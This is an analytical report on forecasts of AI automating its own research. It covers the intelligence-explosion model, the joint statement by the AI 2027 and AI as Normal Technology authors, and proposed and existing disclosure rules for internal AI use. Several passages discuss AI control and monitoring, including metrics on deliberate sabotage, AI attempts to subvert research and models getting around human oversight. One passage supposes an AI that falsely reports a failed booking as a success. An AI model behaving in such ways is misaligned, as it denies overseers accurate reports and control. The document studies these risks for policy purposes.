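Thomas Kwa of METR draws a more optimistic conclusion from rising code output, though he presents it as his own opinion and some of his colleagues disagree. Kwa reasons that if other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would soon run out of uses for extra code. For example, if they had spent half their time coding, they could at most double their research and would need at most twice the code. A much larger increase in code would suggest that the bottleneck isn't strict, unless the extra code is mostly padding. METR thinks Anthropic's internal data could at least partly resolve this.

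### When automated research keeps accelerating

Eth and Davidson examine what would happen after AI had automated all AI research. They assume computing hardware stays the same, so all further progress comes from better software. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on its existing computers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether progress accelerates or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

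They illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the fizzle, and one and a half times as many in the explosion.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
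|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The number of AI researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed increases less than twofold, and slows down if it increases more than twofold. In the explosion example, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so mathematically progress becomes infinite within eight months. In reality, physical limits would end the acceleration at some point.

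Eth and Davidson express the condition for the real world as a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles in capability each time the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, slows if it is below 1, and continues at a steady exponential rate if it is exactly 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 3, the next four doublings take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in this slowing case, AI software would become about 30 times better within a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the current rate of progress, though the starting point would be systems that could already do all AI research.

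Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. For image recognition, the median estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for related fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise their figure to allow for improvements that these studies miss, and their best guess is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

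That is a reasonable argument for taking an explosion seriously, but weak evidence that one would happen. The image-recognition range includes values on both sides of 1, and it is based on the number of people publishing in the field as a stand-in for effort. Past progress also came while computing power was growing quickly. If researchers needed that growth to run their experiments, additional AI researchers on fixed hardware would achieve less than the estimates suggest. Eth and Davidson discuss this obstacle and the months needed to train each new system, but think researchers could plausibly work around both.

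The condition also does not specify how far progress would go before it stopped. On the podcast, Toner divided the usual S-shaped curve of technological progress into a slow start, a steep middle and a ceiling. People tend to expect either a short start, a steep rise and a high ceiling, or the opposite on all three. She thought other combinations deserved more attention. By default, she expected something close to a plateau above human ability but well short of unlimited power, a fizzle that could still transform the world.

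### How each side can explain away contrary data

The workshop's most awkward finding was that new evidence might not show which group was right before the course of AI progress made it obvious. Both groups had assumptions that let them explain any contrary observation as temporary.

In 2025, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign that the models' general intelligence was limited. Someone who expected fast progress could reply that the problem was the software connecting the model to the computer, and that with better tools the model's performance would quickly catch up with its underlying ability.

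Someone who expected fast progress could point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, and argue that automating each task speeds up the automation of the rest. A sceptic could reply that AI has mastered tasks that are unusually easy to describe, separate from other work and score. If so, rapid progress on them only means AI will sooner reach the tasks it can't do.

Steve Newman, one of the workshop's organisers, defended the sceptic's reply in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. In 2005 he and two friends spent about four months building the first version of what became Google Docs, mostly fixing problems as they arose. He later founded Scalyr, where a team that grew to dozens of engineers spent ten years on a system for analysing huge volumes of computer logs. They had to recognise patterns in its failures and plan changes years ahead, which the smaller project had never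 required. Newman concludes that an AI able to complete many separate tasks might still be unable to run a large project.

He therefore would not consider software engineering fully automated until AI could lead projects of 100 person-years. When he wrote in November 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that took a person about two hours. If that task length doubled every seven months, as METR had found, AI would reach 100 person-years around the start of 2035. If it doubled every four months, AI would reach that point in the early 2030s. A reader who works on language models objected that most AI research projects last only three or four months, so companies might automate AI research well before large software projects. The objection is serious because a self-improvement loop requires only automated AI research.

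Both replies in the workshop's examples can be correct, since poor tools do hold models back and some tasks are easier to automate than others. Each reply becomes less convincing if the predicted change keeps failing to arrive, but that may take years. If no serious bottleneck has appeared, observers can't tell whether none exists or research hasn't reached it yet. Setting research directions will probably be the last skill AI learns, so data on it may not appear until shortly before full automation.

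Toner and colleagues write in their report that some observers see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Axios' article about the report, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, mentioned only the first view and presented it as CSET's own.

### Why participants still wanted the data

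The participants disagreed about how likely an explosion was but broadly agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for. Like Cotra, they worried that the effects might reach the outside world late and suddenly. For earlier warning, Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how fast AI moves from coding to running experiments and then to proposing them, which would give some indication of when it might take over the rest of the work.

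Company data could also test parts of the four models. If researchers kept taking on new kinds of work as AI took over their old tasks, that would support the expanding pie. Records of how people spend their time would give a better estimate of *f* than the share of code does. Such evidence would narrow the dispute even if it couldn't show what happens when only a few tasks remain.

A more immediate reason to collect company data is that people will probably check less of the research as AI does more of it, because companies are competing to move fast and even current AI output is hard to review in full. Toner distinguished between a researcher who directs millions of AI agents and one who has started a process without knowing what it is doing. She would rather governments intervened at the point where the first becomes the second than tried to stop the use of AI in research. Records of how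 often people review or correct AI's work could show how close a company is to that point, whichever forecast of AI progress proves right.

In early 2026, outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to reveal. Toner and colleagues note that companies often have little reason to pay to collect this information and may consider it commercially sensitive. Companies may also choose figures that appeal to investors. Workshop participants generally favoured more transparency but disagreed about whether the law should require it and whether the public or only the government should receive the details.

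### Whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields

Even participants who accepted that AI might automate all AI research disagreed about what it could then do in other fields. Some thought such a system would obviously be good at many other things. On the podcast, Toner described one version of their argument, in which the system could train a new model for any task, perhaps after a week of gathering data. Others thought it would still struggle to design biological molecules or plan foreign policy, because it would first have to find out how cells or governments respond.

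Part of the disagreement concerns sample efficiency, or how well a system learns a new task from limited data. A system that needs only a few examples could move quickly from AI research into medicine or manufacturing, while one that needs thousands would have to wait for somebody to collect them. Sample efficiency is close to the general ability that Cotra had suspected might make AI reliable in many fields at once.

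The need for trial and error is another possible obstacle. In many fields, even the best experts have to use the result of one experiment to design the next. Running more copies of an AI doesn't help much if each experiment has to wait for the previous one to finish. Simulations can avoid some of the delay, as they already do for many tasks in robotics, and materials scientists have begun to use laboratories that run experiments automatically. Toner and colleagues think it is not yet clear how many fields could adopt either method.

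A third difficulty is "last-mile" data, the task-specific information a model may need to do a real task well. AI companies have plenty of data on AI research but much less on other industries. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with customers, including farmers in Iowa during a project with the machinery maker John Deere. This shows that adapting AI to a new field took considerable human effort in 2025, though a far more capable system might not need the same help.

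If these obstacles are serious, there will be a delay between the automation of AI research and its main effects on the rest of the world. Governments could use the delay to prepare if someone outside the company knew it had begun. Toner leaned towards expecting such delays, partly because much of the world's equipment is old, and software can do only so much to improve, for example, a ship built in the 1960s.

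This dispute matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor's case than the choice among the four models does, because Narayanan had told Cotra that it would count against his view if skills carried over easily. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated, how useful training in simulation is in the real world, and how well automated data collection works. Much of that evidence would have to come from the fields where people try the systems out, so a company's records of its own research could supply only some of it.

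## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, November 2025

Carlini could not find a near-term disagreement at the CSET workshop, so he wrote down what the two camps agreed on. He based a first draft on conversations with members of both camps at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve, and elsewhere. Five people then rewrote it several times until they were satisfied it represented their views. Narayanan and Kapoor signed for the slow-diffusion camp. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, three of the five people who wrote *AI 2027*, signed for the fast-takeoff camp. Asterisk published the statement on 12 November 2025.

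The joint statement shows that people with opposite expectations of AI can agree on transparency, a question Ball and Kokotajlo's TIME proposal had left open. Its five authors say they disagree wildly about the long-term future, but they all want information about AI development to get from the companies to the public quickly.

A guide Narayanan and Kapoor published two months earlier in AI as Normal Technology helps explain why the search for a disagreement failed. They wrote that people from the *AI 2027* side often asked them what the world would look like in 2027. When they answered that it would look much like 2025, the questioners asked about 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to describe those years because they think such scenarios are meaningful only to someone who already expects superintelligence. The two camps' forecasts could therefore be compared only for the next few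 years, when neither thought drastic change was likely.

The guide also warns against looking for a middle position. Narayanan and Kapoor think the two views rest on different accounts of how technology changes society, so someone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. The joint statement avoids this problem because neither side gives up its forecast.

### The eleven points

The first five points are mostly forecasts, and the other six mostly concern policy:

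1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it can probably switch to another, and automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately.
2. If someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
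4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before that year.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people want and expect. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
7. Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems.
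8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments need the capacity to track and understand AI.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion, or anything like it, would be bad, and governments should be on the lookout for one.

Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. It can learn, adapt to new situations, work on its own and coordinate with others. In a footnote, the three *AI 2027* authors add that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if it matches top humans in most jobs long before it matches them in nearly all. A government that waited for strong AGI before watching AI companies could therefore miss the start of the change.

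The critical systems in point 7 include nuclear weapons, data centres, government decision-making and technology companies themselves. By 2025, Albania already had an AI "minister", at least in name, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked about his company having the first AI chief executive. Outsiders can't check whether an AI company follows point 7 unless they know which decisions it has given to AI, but the authors do not list this among the things companies should disclose.

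### Auditors, researchers and officials

The authors call for mandatory disclosure only in point 8, where they write that developers of the most advanced AI "should be required to be transparent" about their safety measures. They don't say who would impose this requirement or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The requirement covers only safety measures, so a company could meet it without revealing how much of its research AI does.

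The rest of point 8 adds several ways to check companies' claims. It says independent auditors should evaluate the safety of AI systems regularly during training and again at the end. Auditors would then be involved before a company released a model or decided to keep it for itself. This would close the loophole that keeps Britain's AI Security Institute from learning about Agent-2 in the *AI 2027* scenario.

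But auditors who examine a model may not learn how the company uses it. They might find that the model can run experiments without help, and still not know whether ten copies or a hundred thousand are doing so. Employees would know, and the authors want stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also want safe harbours for independent researchers, meaning protection from lawsuits or account bans when they test a company's models in good faith. This would encourage outside testing, mostly of models that people outside the company can already use.

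Finally, developers should publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe for use. These reports resemble the safety cases in Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, which also included whistleblower protection. The joint statement's main addition to that proposal is regular independent audits. "Safe for use" could cover use inside the company as well as by customers, but the authors do not specify.

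Disclosure to a government achieves little if nobody there can interpret the information. In point 9, the authors say they want technical experts in government who can track both the progress of AI capabilities and their diffusion. The fast-takeoff camp expects the first signs of drastic change to appear in AI progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects depend on diffusion, so an office that tracked both would collect evidence relevant to either view.

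The authors also see a role for governments in evaluating models, especially where national security is at stake, and in coordinating defences that AI companies cannot set up alone. Software security is an example. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says one of AI's recent achievements is that the company's Claude Mythos model found new software flaws. Anthropic can report such a flaw, but the people who maintain the software have to fix it.

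Point 9 does not specify an agency, a budget or a legal power to obtain company records. If experts could read only what companies publish, they would know no more about an unreleased model than a well-informed journalist does.

### How each camp reaches point 11

An intelligence explosion is a self-improvement loop that keeps accelerating, as in the explosion model from the CSET workshop. Point 11 also covers "anything remotely similar", so it would apply to rapid improvement that fell well short of an explosion.

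Analysts who expect a fast takeoff point out that OpenAI and Anthropic openly aim to automate their own research. The AI Futures Project quotes Altman as saying that its use to speed up AI research may be the most significant thing about advanced AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate dramatically when AI fully automates that research.

They also expect that methods of controlling AI without solving alignment will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. If they are right, outsiders have limited time to check a company's methods and correct its mistakes. If a company kept its progress secret, that time could run out before anyone else knew it had begun, so this camp wants the information quickly.

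Narayanan and Kapoor's premises seem to make secrecy less of a concern. In their guide, they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives individuals, companies and governments many opportunities to shape the results. They therefore worry less about how fast capabilities develop. They also think a self-improvement loop could run into outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data.

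They can still accept point 11 because it is conditional. Someone can believe that a secret explosion would be dangerous without believing that one is likely. Both sides object to secrecy because it would obstruct oversight and coordination, which may be necessary however transformative AI turns out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide suggests another reason. They write that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to AI systems. Regulators, customers and other institutions have to maintain some of those limits, and they can hardly do so for a system they don't know about.

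This reasoning supports disclosure but makes it less urgent, because a delay of a few months matters little if AI's effects take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor would have a stronger reason for speed if they treated internal use as a kind of deployment, because a company that lets AI agents operate its computers or spend its money could suffer serious failures before any customer sees the model. The authors don't make this argument, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on deployment better than an argument based on an intelligence explosion does.

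### What point 11 would disclose

Under point 11, five kinds of information should flow quickly out of the companies and to the public. Each would reveal something about AI research automation, but also leave something important out:

| Information named in point 11 | What it could reveal | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Latest trends in AI capabilities | Whether models are improving faster than before | How much of the improvement is due to AI's own work |
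| Guidelines and constraints that companies try to build into their models | Which actions a model should refuse or leave to people | What work staff actually give it |
| Alignment and control techniques | How a company trains and supervises its AI systems | How many systems it runs, and for what purpose |
| Safety incidents | Failures during internal use | Any use that goes smoothly |
| Evaluation results | Scores on tests of research skill | How much faster the company's research advances |

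The authors do not ask companies to report how much they use AI internally or how much it has sped up their research. They also do not choose metrics or specify how often companies should publish. The word "latest" suggests that capability trends should include unreleased models, but a company could reasonably claim to have complied by reporting only on the models it sells.

The joint statement therefore doesn't show that both camps want companies to publish how much AI speeds up their research, so support for that has to come from other texts. Narayanan had told Cotra that he strongly supported the access to company data she described. On the other side, Larsen co-wrote the CSET workshop report, which suggests tracking how AI takes over successive stages of research.

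*AI 2027* also treats the research speed-up as a central measure of its forecast. According to Second Thoughts, its authors later estimated that AI's contribution to research speed had reached only 17 percent of what they had predicted for that point. A figure published by an AI company would allow a better comparison if the company measured it well. None of this shows that all five authors would support the same reporting rule.

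### Where the agreement stops

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they consider strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment. On this view, an AI that handles every task in a laboratory might still fail in a hospital or a law firm, and only experience in such places could make it reliable there. They think enlarging language models in the laboratory will not be enough.

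Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade. When the statement appeared, their median dates were 2030, 2035 and 2033. In April they had been 2028, 2031 and 2031.

The AI Futures Project had already replied to the argument about real-world learning. It argued that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed cannot be a fixed limit. A system that learned efficiently from little data could be much faster. It might also learn about society from ChatGPT's conversations, which the AI Futures Project puts at a few hundred million a day. The driving example is a good reason not to treat past delays as permanent. But teenagers start with many years of experience of the physical world, and even a very efficient learner has to wait for the results of a drug trial.

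Narayanan and Kapoor's concession might also be hard to apply. In their guide, they write that people may not know whether someone has built AGI even after the fact, partly because the concept is imprecise. The joint statement's definition helps by listing specific abilities, but observers could still argue about whether a system does "virtually everything" that people can do.

The authors also disagree about benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor think most existing ones have poor construct validity, meaning they do not measure the ability people take them to measure. An AI could beat programmers at the isolated repairs in SWE-Bench, a coding test, and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

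Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that there is a gap between test scores and practical usefulness, but think it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They regard RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of tasks from METR, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. If a company disclosed a sharp rise in its RE-Bench scores under point 11, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen would see evidence that automation was approaching, while Narayanan and Kapoor might see only a model that had become better at RE-Bench. Productivity trials and usage logs would leave less room for that dispute because they concern real work.

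All five authors want more alignment research and other safeguards in case alignment fails, but they disagree about whether those safeguards could ever be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In their guide they go further and say that control without alignment does not seem particularly hard. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that other controls help with weaker systems but consider alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

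Disclosing a company's control techniques would help test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim on current systems. If agents with restricted permissions and close monitoring kept getting around their limits, control would look harder than Narayanan and Kapoor think. Evidence that the agents stayed within their limits would be less informative about the fast-takeoff camp's claim, because that claim concerns systems much more capable than the ones the company had tested.

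### How the forecasts compare with events by October 2026

The authors thought a single AI system might, by 2027 or 2028, beat the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought it might also do so on tests designed to measure progress towards general intelligence, such as ARC-AGI, including its third version.

Evidence of rapid progress on benchmarks came almost immediately. Kapoor's group maintains CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the computational results of scientific papers. According to *AI 146 Chipping In*, Kapoor declared it effectively solved after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95 percent. The model had originally scored 78 percent, but most of the apparent failures were grading errors.

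ARC-AGI-3 places AI in unfamiliar environments that humans can solve. When its full version appeared in March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software for running the test, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the task.

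Whether GPT-6 Astra has saturated the benchmark therefore depends on which software counts. Someone could blame the lower score on poor tools, as in the workshop's example of the mouse and keyboard, and better tools did raise it a great deal. Either way, the forecast that this kind of test might be saturated by 2028 looks sound, and may have been cautious.

OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of SWE-bench, also supported part of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of benchmarks. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty tests can make a model look worse than it is, and seeing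 the problems in training can make it look better. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would apply even to a faultless test, because solving a well-described coding problem is only part of an engineer's job.

The forecast about new science looks less secure. The authors wrote that in early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI "will not be able to independently discover new science". Clark lists AI's co-authorship of new mathematical proofs in 2025 among its achievements, but a co-author may not have worked independently. A stronger challenge came in October 2026. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a collection with many proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI cautioned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

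The joint statement does not define independent discovery. If a person chooses the problem and checks the answer, some readers will say the AI has only helped. It is also unclear whether "science" includes mathematics, where a system can work without a laboratory. If an AI's own proof of a new theorem counts, the forecast may already have failed, more than two years early. If the AI must choose a question about the physical world, design the experiments and establish the answer, mathematical papers do not refute the forecast.

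Their other forecasts are harder to test. None of the authors would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They compare it with a travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure time but will not send the customer to London by mistake. An AI might occasionally make a mistake that serious and then falsely report success. They think AI could perform well on average but much worse than any person in the worst case. Reliable booking in 2029 would not prove them wrong, because they say only that such failures would not greatly surprise them.

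The forecast that AI research will accelerate only moderately before strong AGI is more useful, because a dramatic speed-up could count against it. But outsiders cannot check the forecast without knowing how much research has sped up, and the authors do not ask companies to disclose this. They also do not define "dramatically", so even an accurate company report might not settle whether the forecast had failed.

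### Reactions and the charge that the agreement is too thin

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, endorsed all eleven points. A reader at Asterisk praised the authors for taking away the argument that all caution is pointless because experts disagree. The joint statement weakens that argument at least for transparency, which two prominent authors who reject forecasts of imminent superintelligence also support.

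Another reader asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. He described a future in which AI does 60 to 70 percent of AI research tasks by 2027, including coding, debugging and running experiments, while people still supply the new ideas. He asked whether the *AI 2027* authors would consider that normal, or enough to begin the acceleration they expect. Point 1 suggests that it would still be normal, because people would move to tasks that AI couldn't do. But neither side says how much of the work AI would have to take over before their forecasts diverged.

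The weakness his question exposes also affects policy. On this criticism, the authors have agreed on a direction but left nearly all the difficult choices to others. A legislator could accept all eleven points and still not know which companies a bill should cover, what they must measure, how often they must report, who may see the details or what penalty to set. Companies could also endorse transparency in general and then oppose each specific rule.

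Narayanan and Kapoor's guide contains a partial reply. They consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs, and they warned before the statement appeared that even relatively easy measures would be a huge challenge in practice. In 2026 they still reported a lack of US federal action, which makes the warning look justified but doesn't show that the agreement had to be so vague. The authors could, for example, have asked companies to report which research tasks they had automated, even without agreeing themselves on what would follow from the answers.

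The fast-takeoff camp has another reason to treat the joint statement as a first step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a four-stage plan for reaching a treaty. In the second stage, officials open secure lines of communication and exchange information so that no country mistakes rapid AI development for preparation for an attack. The third stage moves from voluntary transparency to verified limits, and the fourth puts those limits into a formal agreement. The plan depends on information because governments can't verify a limit on work they can't see, so someone who wants such limits has reason to support disclosure, even though they may regard the joint statement as far too weak. Narayanan and Kapoor can support the exchange of information without accepting the later stages.

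In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement in a different way. They argue that to realise AI's benefits, humanity needs an environment in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own affairs. They say it also needs a global security system that keeps relations between competitors stable enough to build that environment. They hope to turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies.

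Their first condition is close to the joint statement's points on misaligned AI and control of critical systems. Their second has no real counterpart in the statement, which mentions national security but does not discuss rivalry between countries. This omission matters for disclosure because a government concerned about foreign rivals might prefer that companies give some details only to officials or auditors, which would conflict with point 11's emphasis on the public.

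The joint statement records what five named people from opposing camps had already accepted. It is therefore better evidence of agreement than the text by Predd and colleagues, which sets out conditions that opponents might come to accept. Neither text would help a legislator much in designing a reporting rule, though point 11 of the joint statement lists kinds of information to report.

The five authors ended the statement by calling for metrics that could show which of their two predicted futures was coming before it arrived, and said they were already working on some together. Narayanan and Kapoor had a related project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks including CORE-Bench. They planned to turn it into an early-warning system that would detect when agents crossed capability thresholds they consider necessary, but not always sufficient, for large real-world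 effects. The system could give warning only about agents its operators could test, so a company would still have to give them access to any model it kept for its own research.

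## Laws and proposals on what companies should report and to whom, 2025 and 2026

The joint statement left open what companies should measure, who should receive the results and whether the law should require any of it. Several research and policy groups proposed answers in 2026. They broadly agree that companies should explain how they keep internal use safe. They disagree much more about whether companies must also reveal how much of their research AI does and how fast that research is going. Existing laws hardly cover either kind of disclosure.

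### What a company could measure

In their CSET report, Toner and colleagues list seven indicators that a company could collect about its own research. They mark only two as ones that both look especially easy to collect now and would be especially valuable. One is measured research progress, such as the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. The other is researchers' own impressions of where the work still needs a person.

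Data on the size and difficulty of the tasks that staff hand to AI would also be especially valuable, but it is harder to collect. A company might record how often people review or correct each type of work, or estimate the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. The gap between a company's internal and released models is easy to report, though Toner and colleagues don't mark it as especially valuable. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Anthropic, which had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. That figure measures the delay, but not how much better the model was than those on sale.

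The other three indicators, which have neither mark, are spending, employment and the mix of research tasks. If a company gave more computing power to experiments designed by AI than to those designed by people, its leaders probably trusted AI's research taste. Employment figures could be slow to change, because a company might sideline its researchers well before it stopped hiring.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They rate how feasible each metric would be to collect and how sensitive it is, meaning how much a company might lose by revealing it. In the table, "oversight" covers people's ability to understand and control the research, how much they actually do so, and how much oversight the research needs.

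| Metric | What it tracks | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Automation, progress | High | Low |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Automation, progress, oversight | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests of whether monitoring catches deliberate sabotage | Oversight | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Oversight | High | Low to moderate |
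| Computing power needed for a given score | Automation, progress | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Automation, progress, oversight | High | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Automation, oversight | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Automation, oversight | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work | Oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
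| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number and performance of researchers | Automation, progress, oversight | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How the company divides its computing power | Automation | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Automation | High | Moderate |
| Actions AI may take with or without approval | Automation, oversight | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

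Some of these would provide what the workshop participants lacked. A company could learn how researchers spend their time by using software that classifies the activity on their screens. If the researchers moved from writing code and designing experiments to directing AI and checking its output, Chan and colleagues would count this as strong evidence of automation. Employees might object to the surveillance, and the software would miss any thinking they do away from their desks.

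Other metrics are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. If a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, computing makes up 75 percent of its research spending. If a larger training run raises its computing bill to $18 billion, that share rises to 90 percent, although AI may be doing no more of the work than before.

Efficiency, the metric closest to the pace of progress, has a similar problem. If a company needs half as much computing power as last year to reach the same test score, its efficiency has doubled, but the figure does not show whether AI, better data or human ideas were responsible. Some improvements also become more valuable as models grow. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times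 as efficient with 30 times the computing power. A company could therefore report a large gain that came mostly from bigger training runs.

The ratings suggest that companies under no obligation to report would publish benchmark scores and staff surveys, which are easy to collect and reveal little to competitors. They would be less likely to disclose AI's part in major decisions or how they divide computing power. Both reveal much more about how a company works, and Chan and colleagues rate both as highly sensitive.

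### Safety and research speed

Information about safety covers what could go wrong during internal use, the safeguards against it and any incidents. Information about research speed covers how much of the research AI does and how much that speeds it up. Both camps want the safety information, as the joint statement shows. Information about research speed is more relevant to their disagreement about the future.

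*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 questions for companies about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The questions also cover released models that the company uses for sensitive work such as AI research. Some of the answers would help to show how far automation had gone. For example, companies would report how long models usually work without human direction, from seconds to days.

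But the four questions that Charnock and colleagues put first are mostly about safety:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and what would it do on finding some?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the systems that train its best models does a human expert review, and how?

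Charnock and colleagues chose these four because the benefits seemed large and the burden on companies small. A company could answer all four without revealing how much its research had sped up. For instance, a reader might learn that experts reviewed 90 percent of the changes, but not that the changes were arriving ten times as fast as a year earlier. They also considered asking how many internal deployments were active at once and how long their tasks were, but gave both a lower priority.

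Some information, such as the share of work that people review, is relevant to both safety and automation. If AI makes capability researchers much more productive but helps safety researchers less, research speed is itself a safety problem, and Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare AI's effect on the productivity of the two groups.

Some companies already treat speed as a safety matter. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Under the capability notice that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024, these companies would therefore now have something to report about research automation. But outsiders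 can't tell from a published threshold how close a company is to it.

A regulator also needs an agreed way to interpret a figure for research speed before acting on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises the proposals of Chan and colleagues for setting no clear limit beyond which automation would be excessive. This is a fair objection to using the metrics to trigger restrictions, but a weaker objection to collecting them, since nobody can choose a sensible limit without some idea of the usual values.

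### What existing rules require

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it follow it to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act followed in December but only takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

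*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these rules as they stood in January 2026. The two state laws are nearly identical on internal use. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks every quarter.

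Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law requires large developers to register with the state, but it lacks the protections that California's law gives some whistleblowers.

Officials receive summaries of the risk assessments but not the data behind them, and neither state has an independent way to check what a company writes. Both laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside a company without defining the word. Between quarterly reports, a company mostly decides which changes matter. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts every day in February. By March it could have very different abilities, even though no single change was large enough to require a disclosure.

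The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to report research automation. A company's report on a model must describe how the company has used it, including to develop other models. But this applies only to models the company puts on the European market. For a model it keeps to itself, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. Toner and colleagues add that the AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU.

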